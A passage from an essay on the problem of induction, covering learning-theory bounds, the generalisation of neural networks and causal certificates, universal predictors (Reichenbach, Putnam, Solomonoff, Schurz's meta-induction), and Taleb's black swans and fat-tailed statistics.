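Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a practical conclusion from the weaker theorem. Many standard learning algorithms need a hypothesis class as well as data, and the bias lies in the user's choice of that class. We can fairly expect the algorithm to do about as well as the best rule in the class, and mathematicians can prove that some algorithms do.

A simple spam filter illustrates how such a proof works. An engineer has 20 suspicious words and wants to choose some of them for a list. The filter will mark a message as spam if it contains at least one word on the list. Each word is either on the list or not, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lists. Suppose one of them sorts all messages correctly. The engineer collects 1,686 i.i.d. labelled messages and picks any list that sorts them all correctly.

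A bad list, meaning one that gets at least 1 per cent of all messages wrong, has at most a 0.99 chance of sorting a random message correctly. Its chance of sorting all 1,686 correctly is at most 0.99¹⁶⁸⁶, or about one in 23 million. Even if nearly all of the million lists were bad, the chance that at least one would pass is less than 5 per cent. So the engineer can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chosen list has an error below 1 per cent.

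In general, the required number of examples is

n = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where M is the number of candidates, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance that the sample misleads. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 69 examples at these settings. But the engineer cannot do without a restricted class. If she allowed every possible way of labelling messages according to which of the 20 words they contain, the formula would require about 73 million examples, although there are only about a million different combinations of words to label. She might as well look up every combination.

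The engineer also assumes that one of her lists is perfect. If none is, she will usually notice, because no list will sort all the examples correctly. She can then choose the list with the fewest errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that its expected error exceeds that of the best list in the class by at most the square root of (ln M)/(2n), where M is the number of lists and n is the number of examples. With her million lists and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. Choosing the list with the most errors leads just as surely to the worst list in the class, which answers the claim that both methods are equally justified. But both results depend on the i.i.d. assumption, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that nobody has justified it, or the choice of class, in general.

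A test on held-out cases requires no hypothesis class. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 i.i.d. held-out cases are enough to estimate a classifier's error to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. A margin of a tenth of a point requires 100 times as many cases, but about 38,000 are enough for 99.9 per cent confidence at the original margin.

Neither calculation distinguishes green from grue. Suppose a hypothesis class contains just two rules, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Both fit any number of emeralds examined before 2101, and both have zero error on further emeralds from the same source. The guarantee is correct for both rules, but it doesn't cover an emerald first examined in 2101, because no sample collected earlier could have included one.

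### Neural networks and simplicity

A neural network is a program with many adjustable parameters, often millions or billions, that engineers tune until its outputs fit the training examples. Its hypothesis class is so large that the bounds above become useless. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters and 50,000 training examples, the square-root formula limits the excess error to about 15, but an error rate cannot be greater than 1.

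In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images in a standard collection and found that ordinary neural networks could learn to reproduce all the labels. A network trained this way can do no better than chance on new images, but the same networks sort new images well when trained on the true labels. The networks can therefore represent rules that fit only the training images as well as rules that also work on new ones. Something in the way people build and train them must lead them to the rules that generalise when the labels have a real pattern.

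One candidate is a bias towards simple rules. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, for which there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Almost all of these are complicated, but when the researchers set a network's parameters at random, it computed simple rules far more often than if all rules were equally likely. When they weakened this bias by changing how they drew the initial parameters, the networks generalised worse from examples of simple rules. This is good evidence that the bias matters, at least in networks small enough to study this way.

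A preference for simple rules does not settle Goodman's riddle, because a rule is simple only relative to a way of describing it. "Green" is simple in our vocabulary, but "grue" is simple in a language that treats it as a basic term. For a neural network, which rules count as simple depends heavily on how engineers encode the inputs. The simplest rule that fits the data may also be wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues built data in which a simple feature and a more complicated one both predicted the label. The networks often relied on the simple feature alone, so they failed when it stopped predicting the label.

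Researchers have also tried to compute useful bounds for large networks from the training data. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved an error of at most about 16 per cent for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The measured error was about 3 per cent. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds for large language models in 2024 by compressing the models. If a model's description fits into k bits, it is one of at most 2^k models, so a short description has the same effect as a small hypothesis class. Unlike earlier bounds for such models, theirs guarantee better performance than random guessing, but they are far from tight and concern only the prediction of the next piece of text.

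Michael Gastpar and colleagues prove a limit on such work in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2024). For networks with far more parameters than training examples, no bound computed only from the training data and the learned rule can be close to the true error for all learning methods and all sources of data. The reason resembles Goodman's. The same data and rule can come from a source on which the rule does well or from one on which it does badly, and a single number cannot be close to the true error in both cases. A bound may still be tight for particular kinds of data, but its user has to assume that the data are of that kind. For someone who only wants to know a network's error rate, it is usually easier to set aside 18,400 cases and test the network on them.

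### A certificate that fails when the truth is not on the list

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, created something close to a grue problem for neural networks, except that people can examine the missing cases today. Each image shows three coloured handwritten digits. The first digit points to the left one of the other two if it is below 5, and to the right one otherwise. The task is to say whether the digit it points to is at least 5. In all the observed images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can get every answer right on these images by reading the shapes of the digits or by reading only their colours.

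Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. But when the researchers changed a single digit, for instance by recolouring it, the networks' answers broke the shape rule in 26 per cent of cases, because the networks had learned the colours. More images of the same kind would not have revealed this. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random colour, the networks' error on the changed images fell to 3 per cent as the number of training images grew.

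To find out which image features a network relies on, Khanzadeh and colleagues begin with a large set of candidate descriptions that all fit the observed images. They find the smallest change to an image for which the candidates make different predictions, run the network on the changed image, and discard the candidates that predicted its output wrongly. They repeat this until no change within a size limit makes the remaining candidates' predicted probabilities differ by more than 0.05. If the original set included a correct description of the network, that description remains, so every remaining candidate predicts the network's output to within 0.05 for all changes within the limit.

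The method needed an average of 13.6 changes per image. The researchers then tried every permitted change to check the certificates. When the set contained a correct description, all 1,728 runs produced a certificate, and every certificate was correct. The networks were built for the purpose, with one internal unit for each digit. Applying the method to a network whose knowledge is spread over many units would first require a reliable way to find the relevant parts.

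The researchers also built three networks for which every candidate was wrong. According to all the candidates, the choice between left and right depended on a particular internal unit, but these networks used a separate route. The method could now change that unit directly as well as alter the images. Since every candidate gave the same prediction for changing the unit, the method found nothing to test there. At the higher of two limits on testing, 97 per cent of the runs ended with a false certificate, and nothing in the procedure indicated a problem. The engineer with the word lists would probably have noticed that no list fitted her messages, but these candidates fitted every observed image.

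Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend also trying some random changes, including ones on which the candidates agree. Twenty random changes exposed 69 per cent of the false certificates. If the candidates are wrong on 10 per cent of the permitted changes, about 30 random ones give a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. If they are wrong on 1 per cent, it takes about 300. Passing these tests makes large errors unlikely among the changes that somebody thought to permit, but it does not prove that the set contains a correct description.

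## Universal predictors: whether one method can succeed wherever any method can

The false certificates for neural networks arose because every candidate description was wrong. A forecaster can seldom be sure that her list of candidates contains the truth, but she may be able to guarantee that she will do about as well as the best candidate on it. Some philosophers hope to answer Hume with this kind of guarantee. They accept that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but they try to prove that it will succeed if any method does.

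### Reichenbach's vindication

Hans Reichenbach made the best-known early attempt in the 1930s. He compared us to a gravely ill patient whose doctor is unsure whether an operation will help but knows that nothing else can. Such a patient has good reason to agree to the operation.

Reichenbach thought that scientific inference comes down to estimating limiting frequencies. If the share of rainy days approaches 0.3 as more days are counted, then 0.3 is the limiting frequency of rain. His straight rule uses the share observed so far as the estimate, so after 30 rainy days in 100 it gives 0.3. If a limit exists, these estimates approach it by definition, and if none exists, no method can find it. The straight rule therefore finds the limit if any method does.

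But infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. One answers 0.9 for the first million days, whatever the weather, and follows the straight rule from then on. It also finds every limit that exists, so Reichenbach's argument gives us no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.9 after 100 days. Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, describes the argument as proving both too much and too little. It proves too little because people can also forecast well when there is no limiting frequency. Suppose it rains for one day, stays dry for two, rains for four, stays dry for eight, and so on. The share of rainy days keeps swinging between one third and about two thirds, yet anyone who notices the doubling can forecast every day correctly.

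A clairvoyant could predict events correctly even if they followed no pattern. Reichenbach replied that users of the straight rule would notice how often she was right and expect her to go on being right. This applies the rule to forecasters as well as to the events they forecast, and he never worked out how a single rule could predict both.

### Mixing predictors

Suppose we record each day as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A predictor takes the digits so far and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. We can score it by logarithmic loss. If it assigned probability p to the digit that came next, it loses −log₂ p bits, which is 0 bits if p was 1, 1 bit if p was 1/2, and 2 bits if p was 1/4. Its total loss on a sequence is then −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the whole sequence. Its regret relative to a rival is its total loss minus the rival's.

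To build a mixture, we give predictor number i a positive weight w(i), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. If Pᵢ(x) is the probability that predictor i gives to the sequence x, the mixture gives x the probability

M(x) = w(1)P₁(x) + w(2)P₂(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term w(i)Pᵢ(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

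−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Pᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

The left side is the mixture's loss, and −log₂ Pᵢ(x) is the loss of predictor i. The mixture's regret relative to predictor i is therefore at most −log₂ w(i). For a weight of 1/1024 this is 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The bound applies to the total regret, so after 1,000 days the average is at most 0.01 bits a day. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bound holds on every possible sequence.

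The mixture's forecast is a weighted average of the predictors' forecasts. After each day, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the actual weather, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose there are 1,024 predictors with equal weights, each certain that the weather will repeat a different ten-day pattern forever, and one of them is right. On each of the first ten days, half of the remaining predictors expect rain, so the mixture gives rain a probability of 1/2 and loses 1 bit. After ten days only the correct predictor remains, so the mixture has lost exactly 10 bits and will lose no more. If the weather does not repeat, all the predictors fail, and so does the mixture.

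The list of predictors can be endless, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Predictor number 10 then has a weight of 1/1024, and the guarantee allows a regret of 10 bits relative to it, but a million bits relative to predictor number one million. Someone who gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day loses only about 30,000 bits in a lifetime, so a guarantee of a million bits is worthless for human purposes.

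### Putnam's diagonal argument

A computable predictor is one whose forecasts a computer program can calculate. People can presumably use only computable methods, so a mixture of all of them seems ideal, because its regret relative to any one of them would never exceed a fixed number of bits. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable method can guarantee this.

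His target was the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to use logical relations to determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, much as deductive logic determines whether a conclusion follows. When there are two possible outcomes, Carnap's family of rules gives the next success a probability of (s + λ/2)/(n + λ) after s successes in n trials. The number λ determines how slowly the learner responds to experience. Setting λ = 0 gives the straight rule, and λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession. As λ approaches infinity, the probability approaches 1/2 whatever the evidence. The rules of probability do not determine which λ to use.

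Putnam asked two things of a universal method. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. He proved that no method can do both, and the proof is easiest to follow as a recipe:

1. Take any computable predictor and calculate the probability it gives to 1 as the first digit.
2. If this probability is 1/2 or less, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
3. Give the predictor the digits written so far, calculate its probability for another 1, and choose the next digit by the same test.
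4. Continue in this way forever.

A program can carry out the recipe, so the resulting sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the actual next digit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit a day. A rival that runs the recipe and forecasts its output loses nothing. The predictor's regret relative to this rival therefore keeps growing, and is at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 days.

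The recipe gives a very simple sequence when applied to Laplace's rule. The rule starts with a probability of 1/2 for a 1, so we write 1. Its probability for another 1 is then 2/3, so we write 0. After one of each, the probability is back at 1/2, so we write 1. The sequence continues as 101010…, but the rule's predictions depend only on how many 1s and 0s have appeared, so they never reflect the alternation.

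We could mix Laplace's rule with one that predicts alternation, but the mixture would also be computable, so the recipe would produce another sequence on which it fails. The mixture of all computable predictors avoids this only because it is not computable. So no program can list all the computable predictors and nothing else, because we could use such a list to compute the mixture and then construct a sequence on which it fails.

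### Solomonoff's and Levin's attempted escape

Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. They used a larger collection of programs, including those that print some digits and then run forever without printing another. A program can list all of these because it doesn't have to determine first which ones will keep printing.

Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose each binary digit of a program for a universal computer, which can run any program. Solomonoff's probability for a sequence is the chance that the program's output begins with that sequence. Any given 100-digit program has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being chosen. If one such program prints a million 1s, that sequence has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, whereas it would have a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ if we tossed the coin to choose the sequence directly. Since some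 programs stop printing, the probabilities that the next digit is 0 and that it is 1 may add up to less than 1.

No program can calculate these probabilities exactly, but a program can approach them from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the probabilities of those that have printed the sequence. The estimate never falls, and it gets as close as we like to the true value, although we never know how close it is. Levin's collection of all probability assignments that a program can approach from below contains a mixture of all its members. The collection therefore seems to have a universal member that meets the same standard of computability as its rivals, which Putnam ruled out for computable predictors.

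Sterkenburg judges the escape unsuccessful because forecasters need a probability for the next digit, not for a whole sequence. To get the probability that the next digit is 1, we divide the probability of the sequence so far followed by a 1 by the probability of the sequence so far. Our estimates of both probabilities keep rising, so the quotient can go up or down. He also proves that no program can approach these forecasts from below by any other method. Suppose one could. We write 1s and run the program on longer and longer rows of them until it gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because a sequence of nothing but 1s is computable and a universal predictor has to learn it. We then write a 0, go back to writing 1s until it happens again, and write another 0, continuing in this way. The whole sequence is computable, but the predictor repeatedly gives the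 wrong digit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern.

A program can still produce estimates of Solomonoff's forecasts that eventually settle, but they may rise or fall before then. Someone who must give a forecast today has to stop the calculation. If she has a computable rule for when to stop, her forecasts are computable and Putnam's recipe defeats them. Without such a rule, no program can carry out her method. A version of the diagonal argument also applies to the collection of all predictors whose forecasts a program can approximate in this weaker way, so admitting them all does not help.

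Supporters of Solomonoff's predictor could concede that it is not a usable method and value it only because it learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg replies that the plain mixture of computable predictors also learns every computable pattern, and its probabilities add up to 1. Both predictors also depend on the assumption that a computable process generates the data. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature did not share statisticians' limits on computation. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method is possible, and he is right if a method must be something people can carry out.

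### Whether the approach justifies Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, and the ancient philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that Solomonoff's approach follows both. The approach keeps every program that fits the observations but gives shorter ones more weight, so a program ten binary digits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The treatise adds that Solomonoff induction arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

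A program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Supporters answer with the invariance theorem. One universal computer can run another's programs once it has read a fixed translation program, so a sequence's shortest descriptions on the two computers differ in length by at most that of a translation program. But a translation program can be arbitrarily long. If it has 1,000 binary digits, the two computers' probabilities for the same sequence may differ by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The choice of computer can therefore favour "grue" over "green", just as the choice of vocabulary can.

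Sterkenburg's deeper objection is that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. We get exactly the same collection of universal predictors if we mix all of Levin's probability assignments using any computable positive weights, which need not depend on program length. These predictors learn every computable pattern because they give every candidate some weight, not because they favour short programs.

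A weak form of the razor still holds. Infinitely many positive weights can add up to at most 1 only if they shrink towards zero, so very long programs must get very small weights. But we can still rank any million programs however we like, and in practice people have to choose between hypotheses such as green and grue, which are both short.

Solomonoff called his probabilities "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" that practical methods could approximate. But every computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer, so the standard doesn't rule any of them out. Mingard and colleagues saw a resemblance between Solomonoff induction and their small neural networks' preference for simple rules. Sterkenburg finds this preference interesting, but thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data it suits than to treat it as an approximation of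 a universal standard.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz compares a forecaster only with the methods she has access to, meaning those whose predictions and past records she can see. These might include three weather models, an almanac and a neighbour who predicts rain when his knee aches. Schurz calls learning from the records of methods meta-induction, and he calls ordinary induction about events, such as rain and sunrises, object-induction.

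The simplest meta-inductive strategy is to copy whichever method has done best so far, but it can fail badly. Suppose one method always forecasts rain, another always forecasts a dry day, and the forecaster must also choose one or the other. She could be wrong every day, even though one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. She can avoid this if she is allowed to give any number between 0 and 1. If she says 0.7, she loses 0.3 when it rains and 0.7 when it stays dry. Under this scoring rule, the loss from an average of several forecasts is never greater than the average of their losses, so she can safely average the methods' forecasts instead of copying one.

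If she has m methods and knows that she will make n forecasts, she gives each method a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far and η is √(8 ln m / n). Her average regret relative to the best method is then at most

√(ln m / (2n))

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, with losses between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.034. If the best method loses 0.20 a day on average, she loses at most 0.234. A method with a total loss 10 points higher than the leader's has about a quarter of the leader's weight, and one with a total loss 50 points higher has about a thousandth. With a million methods instead of ten, the bound rises only to 0.083. If she doesn't know the number of rounds in advance, Schurz gives a looser bound of 1.77√(ln m / n), or about 0.085 for 10 methods and 1,000 rounds.

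Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this guarantee holds even if the days are dependent, their source changes, or an enemy chooses the weather after seeing her forecast. But it only limits how much worse she does than the best of her own methods. If those methods and her way of combining them are all computable, we can apply Putnam's recipe to her own forecasts. On the resulting sequence she loses at least 0.5 a day. Since her regret after 1,000 days is at most 0.034 a day, even the best of her ten methods has lost at least 0.466 a day, which is hardly better than forecasting 0.5 every day. Her regret is low because all her methods have failed, while a person outside her pool who knows the recipe would make no mistakes.

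### From good records to ordinary induction

Schurz uses this result in a two-step answer to Hume. He first argues that meta-induction is justified because it provably does about as well as the best accessible method in the long run, whatever happens. He then observes that object-induction has so far been more successful than rivals such as soothsaying and astrology, so people who follow meta-induction should favour object-induction now. This avoids Hume's circle because the theorem, not the past success of induction, justifies relying on records. The same argument would justify following a clairvoyant if she had the better record.

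In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg identifies object-induction with scientific method and thinks the argument may come as close to justifying induction as we can get. But he notes that it needs a very strong claim about science's record. If science competes with 1,000 other methods, each with a hundredth of its weight, it has the largest single weight but only one eleventh of the total, so the others could outvote it. Science must have done so much better than the others that the weighted average nearly matches its forecast. Even then, the argument supports following science only for now, because other methods may start to do better.

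Other critics reject even this limited conclusion. They argue that a near match between object-induction and meta-induction does not justify object-induction unless the two succeed for the same reasons. A coin toss may happen to agree with a careful forecast, but that does not justify forecasting by coin toss. This objection matters less to someone who only has to decide what to forecast tomorrow, because she can use the weighted average itself.

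People may also dispute the track records. Followers of many religions cite prophecies that they say came true, and meta-induction does not rule out prophecy in advance. Schurz answers that reports of success count only if several independent observers confirm them, and he knows of no prophecy that meets this standard. This demand is reasonable, but anyone who makes it already relies on a view about which witnesses to trust.

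### How large the pool may be

Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that no strategy can be optimal for every infinite pool of methods. In a companion paper, Sterkenburg (2019) argued that Schurz's justification requires a guarantee that also covers a growing pool, since people keep inventing methods. Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools whose size grows more slowly than exponentially. This limit matters because if the number of methods doubles every round, ln m in the regret formula grows as fast as n, and the bound never approaches zero.

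The restriction to accessible methods also lets Schurz avoid Putnam's objection. A method nobody has thought of may succeed where the whole pool fails, but Schurz does not promise to match it. He considers such methods irrelevant because nobody could choose them. This is a fair standard for judging a forecaster, but it does not ensure that the forecasts are accurate enough for a farmer who needs to know whether it will rain.

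### Wolpert's objection

David Wolpert extends his no-free-lunch argument to meta-induction. Averaged over all possible histories, a forecaster who favours the methods with the worst records does as well as one who favours those with the best. This holds even if she can hedge, because any forecast's loss if it rains and its loss if it stays dry add up to 1.

Like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Schurz objects to giving every history the same weight. His own guarantee holds for each history separately, so it does not depend on how we weight them. Wolpert thought Schurz favoured Laplace's uniform prior. Schurz denies this, because the meta-inductivist can pool forecasts based on that prior with forecasts based on Wolpert's equal weights and see which do better.

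Schurz accepts Wolpert's point that other weights would favour following the methods with the worst records just as strongly. But the meta-inductivist can add this rival strategy to her pool, and if it does well, she will soon be following it. The rival has no similar guarantee. If it rains every day, someone who keeps following the method with the worst record will be wrong every day, however many good methods she can see. This answers Wolpert on regret, but he is right that the theorem gives us no reason to expect that any method will do well.

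### Grue methods in the pool

Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, accepts Schurz's mathematics but asks what exactly has the good record. Object-induction has worked well for sunrises and the mass of electrons, but not for share prices. Schurz and Paul Thorn suggest identifying good inductions with Norton's material theory, which judges them by local facts. Bakshi objects that the material theory and meta-induction can disagree. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride forms crystals of the same shape as barium chloride. For Norton, a general fact about crystals made this a good inference at once, whereas a meta-inductivist would first want a record of success. Schurz could reply that chemists' practice of relying on such facts already had a long record, but he would then have to say which inferences belong to that practice.

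Many methods also have the same track record as object-induction but make different forecasts about the future. One forecasts that emeralds will be green until the end of 2100 and blue from then on. If the pool contains only this method and one that always forecasts green, the two have equal weight when a miner digs up the first emerald of 2101, and the weighted average gives green a probability of 1/2.

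Schurz replies that nobody has used such methods and that people can keep track of only finitely many. He also has a theorem that, with a suitable strategy, a forecaster who tracks only simple methods will in the long run do as well as any method that switches between them, provided that the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. If emeralds do turn out blue in 2101, she will therefore recover after some mistakes. But the theorem limits only her average loss, so she could still be wrong about the first blue emerald.

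## Taleb's turkey: rare events that past data do not show

A forecaster who is wrong about the first blue emerald can do better with the next one, but some mistakes leave no chance to forecast again. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describes a turkey that people feed for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to the turkey's evidence that humans care about its welfare, and on day 1,001 they kill it. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another meal that morning is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999, higher than on any earlier day.

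### What the turkey adds to Hume

Hume's argument is the same whether a failed expectation leads to a stomach ache or a death, but Taleb is concerned with how much harm the failure does. A turkey that forecasts a meal every morning is right 1,000 times out of 1,001. That record is excellent by most scoring rules, but the one error matters more than all the correct forecasts together.

The butcher in Taleb's story has seen the same 1,000 meals as the turkey, but the slaughter doesn't surprise him because he planned it. Similarly, Taleb (2020) writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the terrorists. His testimony to the US Congress, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, describes Black Swans as large and consequential deviations that a given observer does not see coming, although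 the observer thinks he predicted them. Taleb concludes that nobody can build an objective probability model of Black Swans, because whether an event is one depends on what the observer knew.

People who have lost a fortune have a motive to claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and a drawback of the definition is that it gives them a respectable excuse. We can check their claim only by finding out what they, and others in a position to know, believed before the loss.

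Taleb also insists that his idea "is not about fat tails". A quantity is fat-tailed if its extreme values are frequent and large enough that a few of them dominate its total or average. The turkey's death isn't fat-tailed, because the loss is limited to one life. A publisher's income is fat-tailed if a few bestsellers bring in most of it, but a publisher who knows this isn't surprised when one book outsells all the others. Taleb calls such an event a Grey Swan, because it is rare and important but consistent with the observer's model. Fat tails make Black Swans worse by making the unexpected events larger, but they can also work in someone's favour. A biotechnology company's past results may understate its prospects, because the one drug that would pay for all the failures may not have appeared yet.

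### The regress of Taleb and Pilpel

To estimate its chance of losing a billion dollars in a day, a bank needs a probability distribution, which gives a probability for every range of gains and losses. But the bank can observe only the gains and losses themselves. Taleb and Pilpel (2004) argue in *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution* that this leads to a regress. The bank needs enough data to identify the distribution, but how much is enough depends on the distribution. A few years of records may be enough if the distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve), but the bank's evidence that it is Gaussian comes from those same records.

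Hume's sceptic doubts that the future will resemble the past. Taleb and Pilpel's difficulty remains even for someone who is sure that the same source will produce tomorrow's results, because the source may be capable of things it has not yet done. To show how much depends on the source, they imagine a person who runs a program behind a veil and reveals only its output. They consider four kinds of program:

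1. The program rolls a die. No result can lie outside the range from 1 to 6, so no single roll changes the average much, and the observed average soon comes close to the true one.
2. The program draws numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Any number is possible in principle, but extreme ones are so improbable that they contribute almost nothing to the average. An observer who has never seen one is hardly misled.
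3. The program usually draws from one Gaussian distribution but occasionally, say once in 1,000 draws, from another with a much larger average or spread. Until a rare draw occurs, the output looks like that of the second program.
4. The program keeps changing unpredictably, or it draws from a distribution with such fat tails that it has no finite average. The observed average then never settles.

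In the third program, the observer can be completely wrong while everything looks normal. Suppose a trading strategy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $2,000 each day and otherwise earns $1. On average it loses about $1 a day. The chance of getting through 1,000 days without a loss is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A trader who does so has a record of earning exactly $1 every day. After one year of 250 trading days, about 78 per cent of traders using this strategy will have such a record.

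The two versions of the fourth program, which Taleb and Pilpel treat as equivalent, are alike only in that the average never settles. An observer can estimate the median, the value that half the results exceed, even when no average exists, provided the source stays the same. If it keeps changing, she may not be able to estimate anything.

Taleb and Pilpel conclude that if the program could be of the third or fourth kind, the observer cannot give extreme results any meaningful probability. This is too strong as a general claim, because it depends on what else she knows. They point out that a million coin tosses do not rule out the coin exploding like a nuclear bomb on the next toss. People rule out the explosion because they know some physics. The argument is much stronger when past results are the observer's only evidence, which Taleb and Pilpel think is the usual situation of risk managers.

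Some guarantees also avoid the regress. Hoeffding's inequality requires i.i.d. cases, but the user doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution. Taleb accepts that observed frequencies approach the true ones whatever the distribution. With 1,000 days of results, our trader can use the inequality to estimate her share of losing days to within five percentage points. But she loses money on only 0.1% of days, so an estimate that is correct to within five points can miss those days entirely, and they determine whether she makes money overall. The regress is therefore mainly a problem for people who need to know an average when rare cases can be very large.

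### How slowly an average can settle

Taleb calls the domain of thin-tailed quantities Mediocristan and that of fat-tailed ones Extremistan. If two people's heights total 4.1 metres, each is most probably about 2.05 metres tall, but if two people's wealth totals $36 million, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Under a Gaussian distribution, two separate events beyond three standard deviations are about 1,800 times as probable as one event beyond six. In Extremistan, the one larger event is more probable than the two smaller ones.

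The standard model of a fat-tailed quantity is the Pareto distribution. If L is the smallest possible value, the chance that the quantity exceeds x is (L/x)^α, where α is called the tail exponent. A lower exponent means fatter tails. If the richest fifth of a population owns 80 per cent of the wealth, as in the 80/20 rule, α is ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.16. A fifth of the population then has more than four times the minimum wealth, a twenty-fifth has more than sixteen times, and so on.

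Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how fast the average of a sample approaches the true average as the sample grows. Suppose we add up n independent values. For a Gaussian, the typical error of the total grows in proportion to √n, because high and low values partly cancel. For a fat-tailed quantity with an exponent between 1 and 2, it grows in proportion to n^(1/α), because no ordinary run of low values offsets a huge one. To get the error of the average, we divide by n:

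error of the average ∝ n^(1/α) / n = n^−(1 − 1/α)

To halve this error, we need k times as much data, where k^(1 − 1/α) = 2. Solving for k gives

k = 2^(α/(α − 1))

The Gaussian behaves like α = 2, so k is 4. For the Pareto distribution behind the 80/20 rule, k is about 148. Doubling the accuracy that 1,000 observations give would take 4,000 observations from the Gaussian but about 148,000 from the Pareto distribution. The formula is exact for a family called the stable distributions, and Pareto samples approach it as they grow.

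| Tail exponent α | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.16 (80/20 rule) | 148 times | 16 million times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |
| 1 or less | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Small samples usually underestimate average wealth because most of them contain too few very rich people. Under the 80/20 rule, the true average is about 7.2 times the minimum, and about 90 per cent of people have less than the average.

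The factor of 148 applies to quantities like wealth, but for daily changes in market prices, Taleb cites studies that put α between 2 and 3. In that range, the average change settles about as fast as a Gaussian average does once the sample is large. But risk managers also need the standard deviation, which they calculate from squared changes. Squaring a quantity halves its tail exponent. If α is 3 for the changes, it is 1.5 for their squares, and halving the error takes 8 times as much data. If α is 2.5 for the changes, it takes 32 times as much.

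A paper that Taleb attached to his testimony shows how bad the problem becomes with fourth powers, which statisticians use to calculate kurtosis, a common measure of departure from the Gaussian. He examined 43 economic variables over periods of up to 56 years. For silver, a single day in 46 years contributed 94 per cent of the sum of fourth powers, and for the S&P 500 share index, a single day in 56 years contributed 79 per cent. If the data were Gaussian, he would have expected the largest of 10,000 days to contribute about 0.6 per cent. Fourth powers exaggerate the role of extreme days, since a change ten times as large counts 10,000 times as much. Even so, contributions this large are strong evidence that these price changes are not Gaussian, and kurtosis calculated from such data depends mainly on whether the sample includes one particular day.

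### "Ten sigma" in 1998

In the summer of 1998, the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost most of its capital, and a group of banks rescued it with guidance from the US central bank. Two of its partners had recently won the Nobel prize in economics. Taleb recalls hearing partners say that the fund had suffered a "10 sigma" event, a loss ten standard deviations from the average. Under a Gaussian distribution, the chance of a loss at least that large is about one in 1.3 × 10²³. If that is the chance on any given day, such a loss should occur about once in 5 × 10²⁰ years, which is tens of billions of times the age of the universe.

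The partners meant that they had been unlucky. Taleb replies with what he calls Wittgenstein's ruler. If someone measures a table with a ruler he has no reason to trust, the result may reveal more about the ruler than about the table. Bayes's rule makes this precise. For two rival models, it says that

odds after the loss = odds before the loss × (probability of the loss under model 1 / probability of the loss under model 2)

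Model 1 is the Gaussian, and Taleb's rival is a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fat tails, with a tail exponent of 2. Under the rival, the chance of a loss more than ten units from the centre is one in 203. The loss therefore multiplies the odds on the Gaussian by about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹. For someone who began 99.9999 per cent sure of the Gaussian, the odds go from a million to one in its favour to about 650 trillion to one against it.

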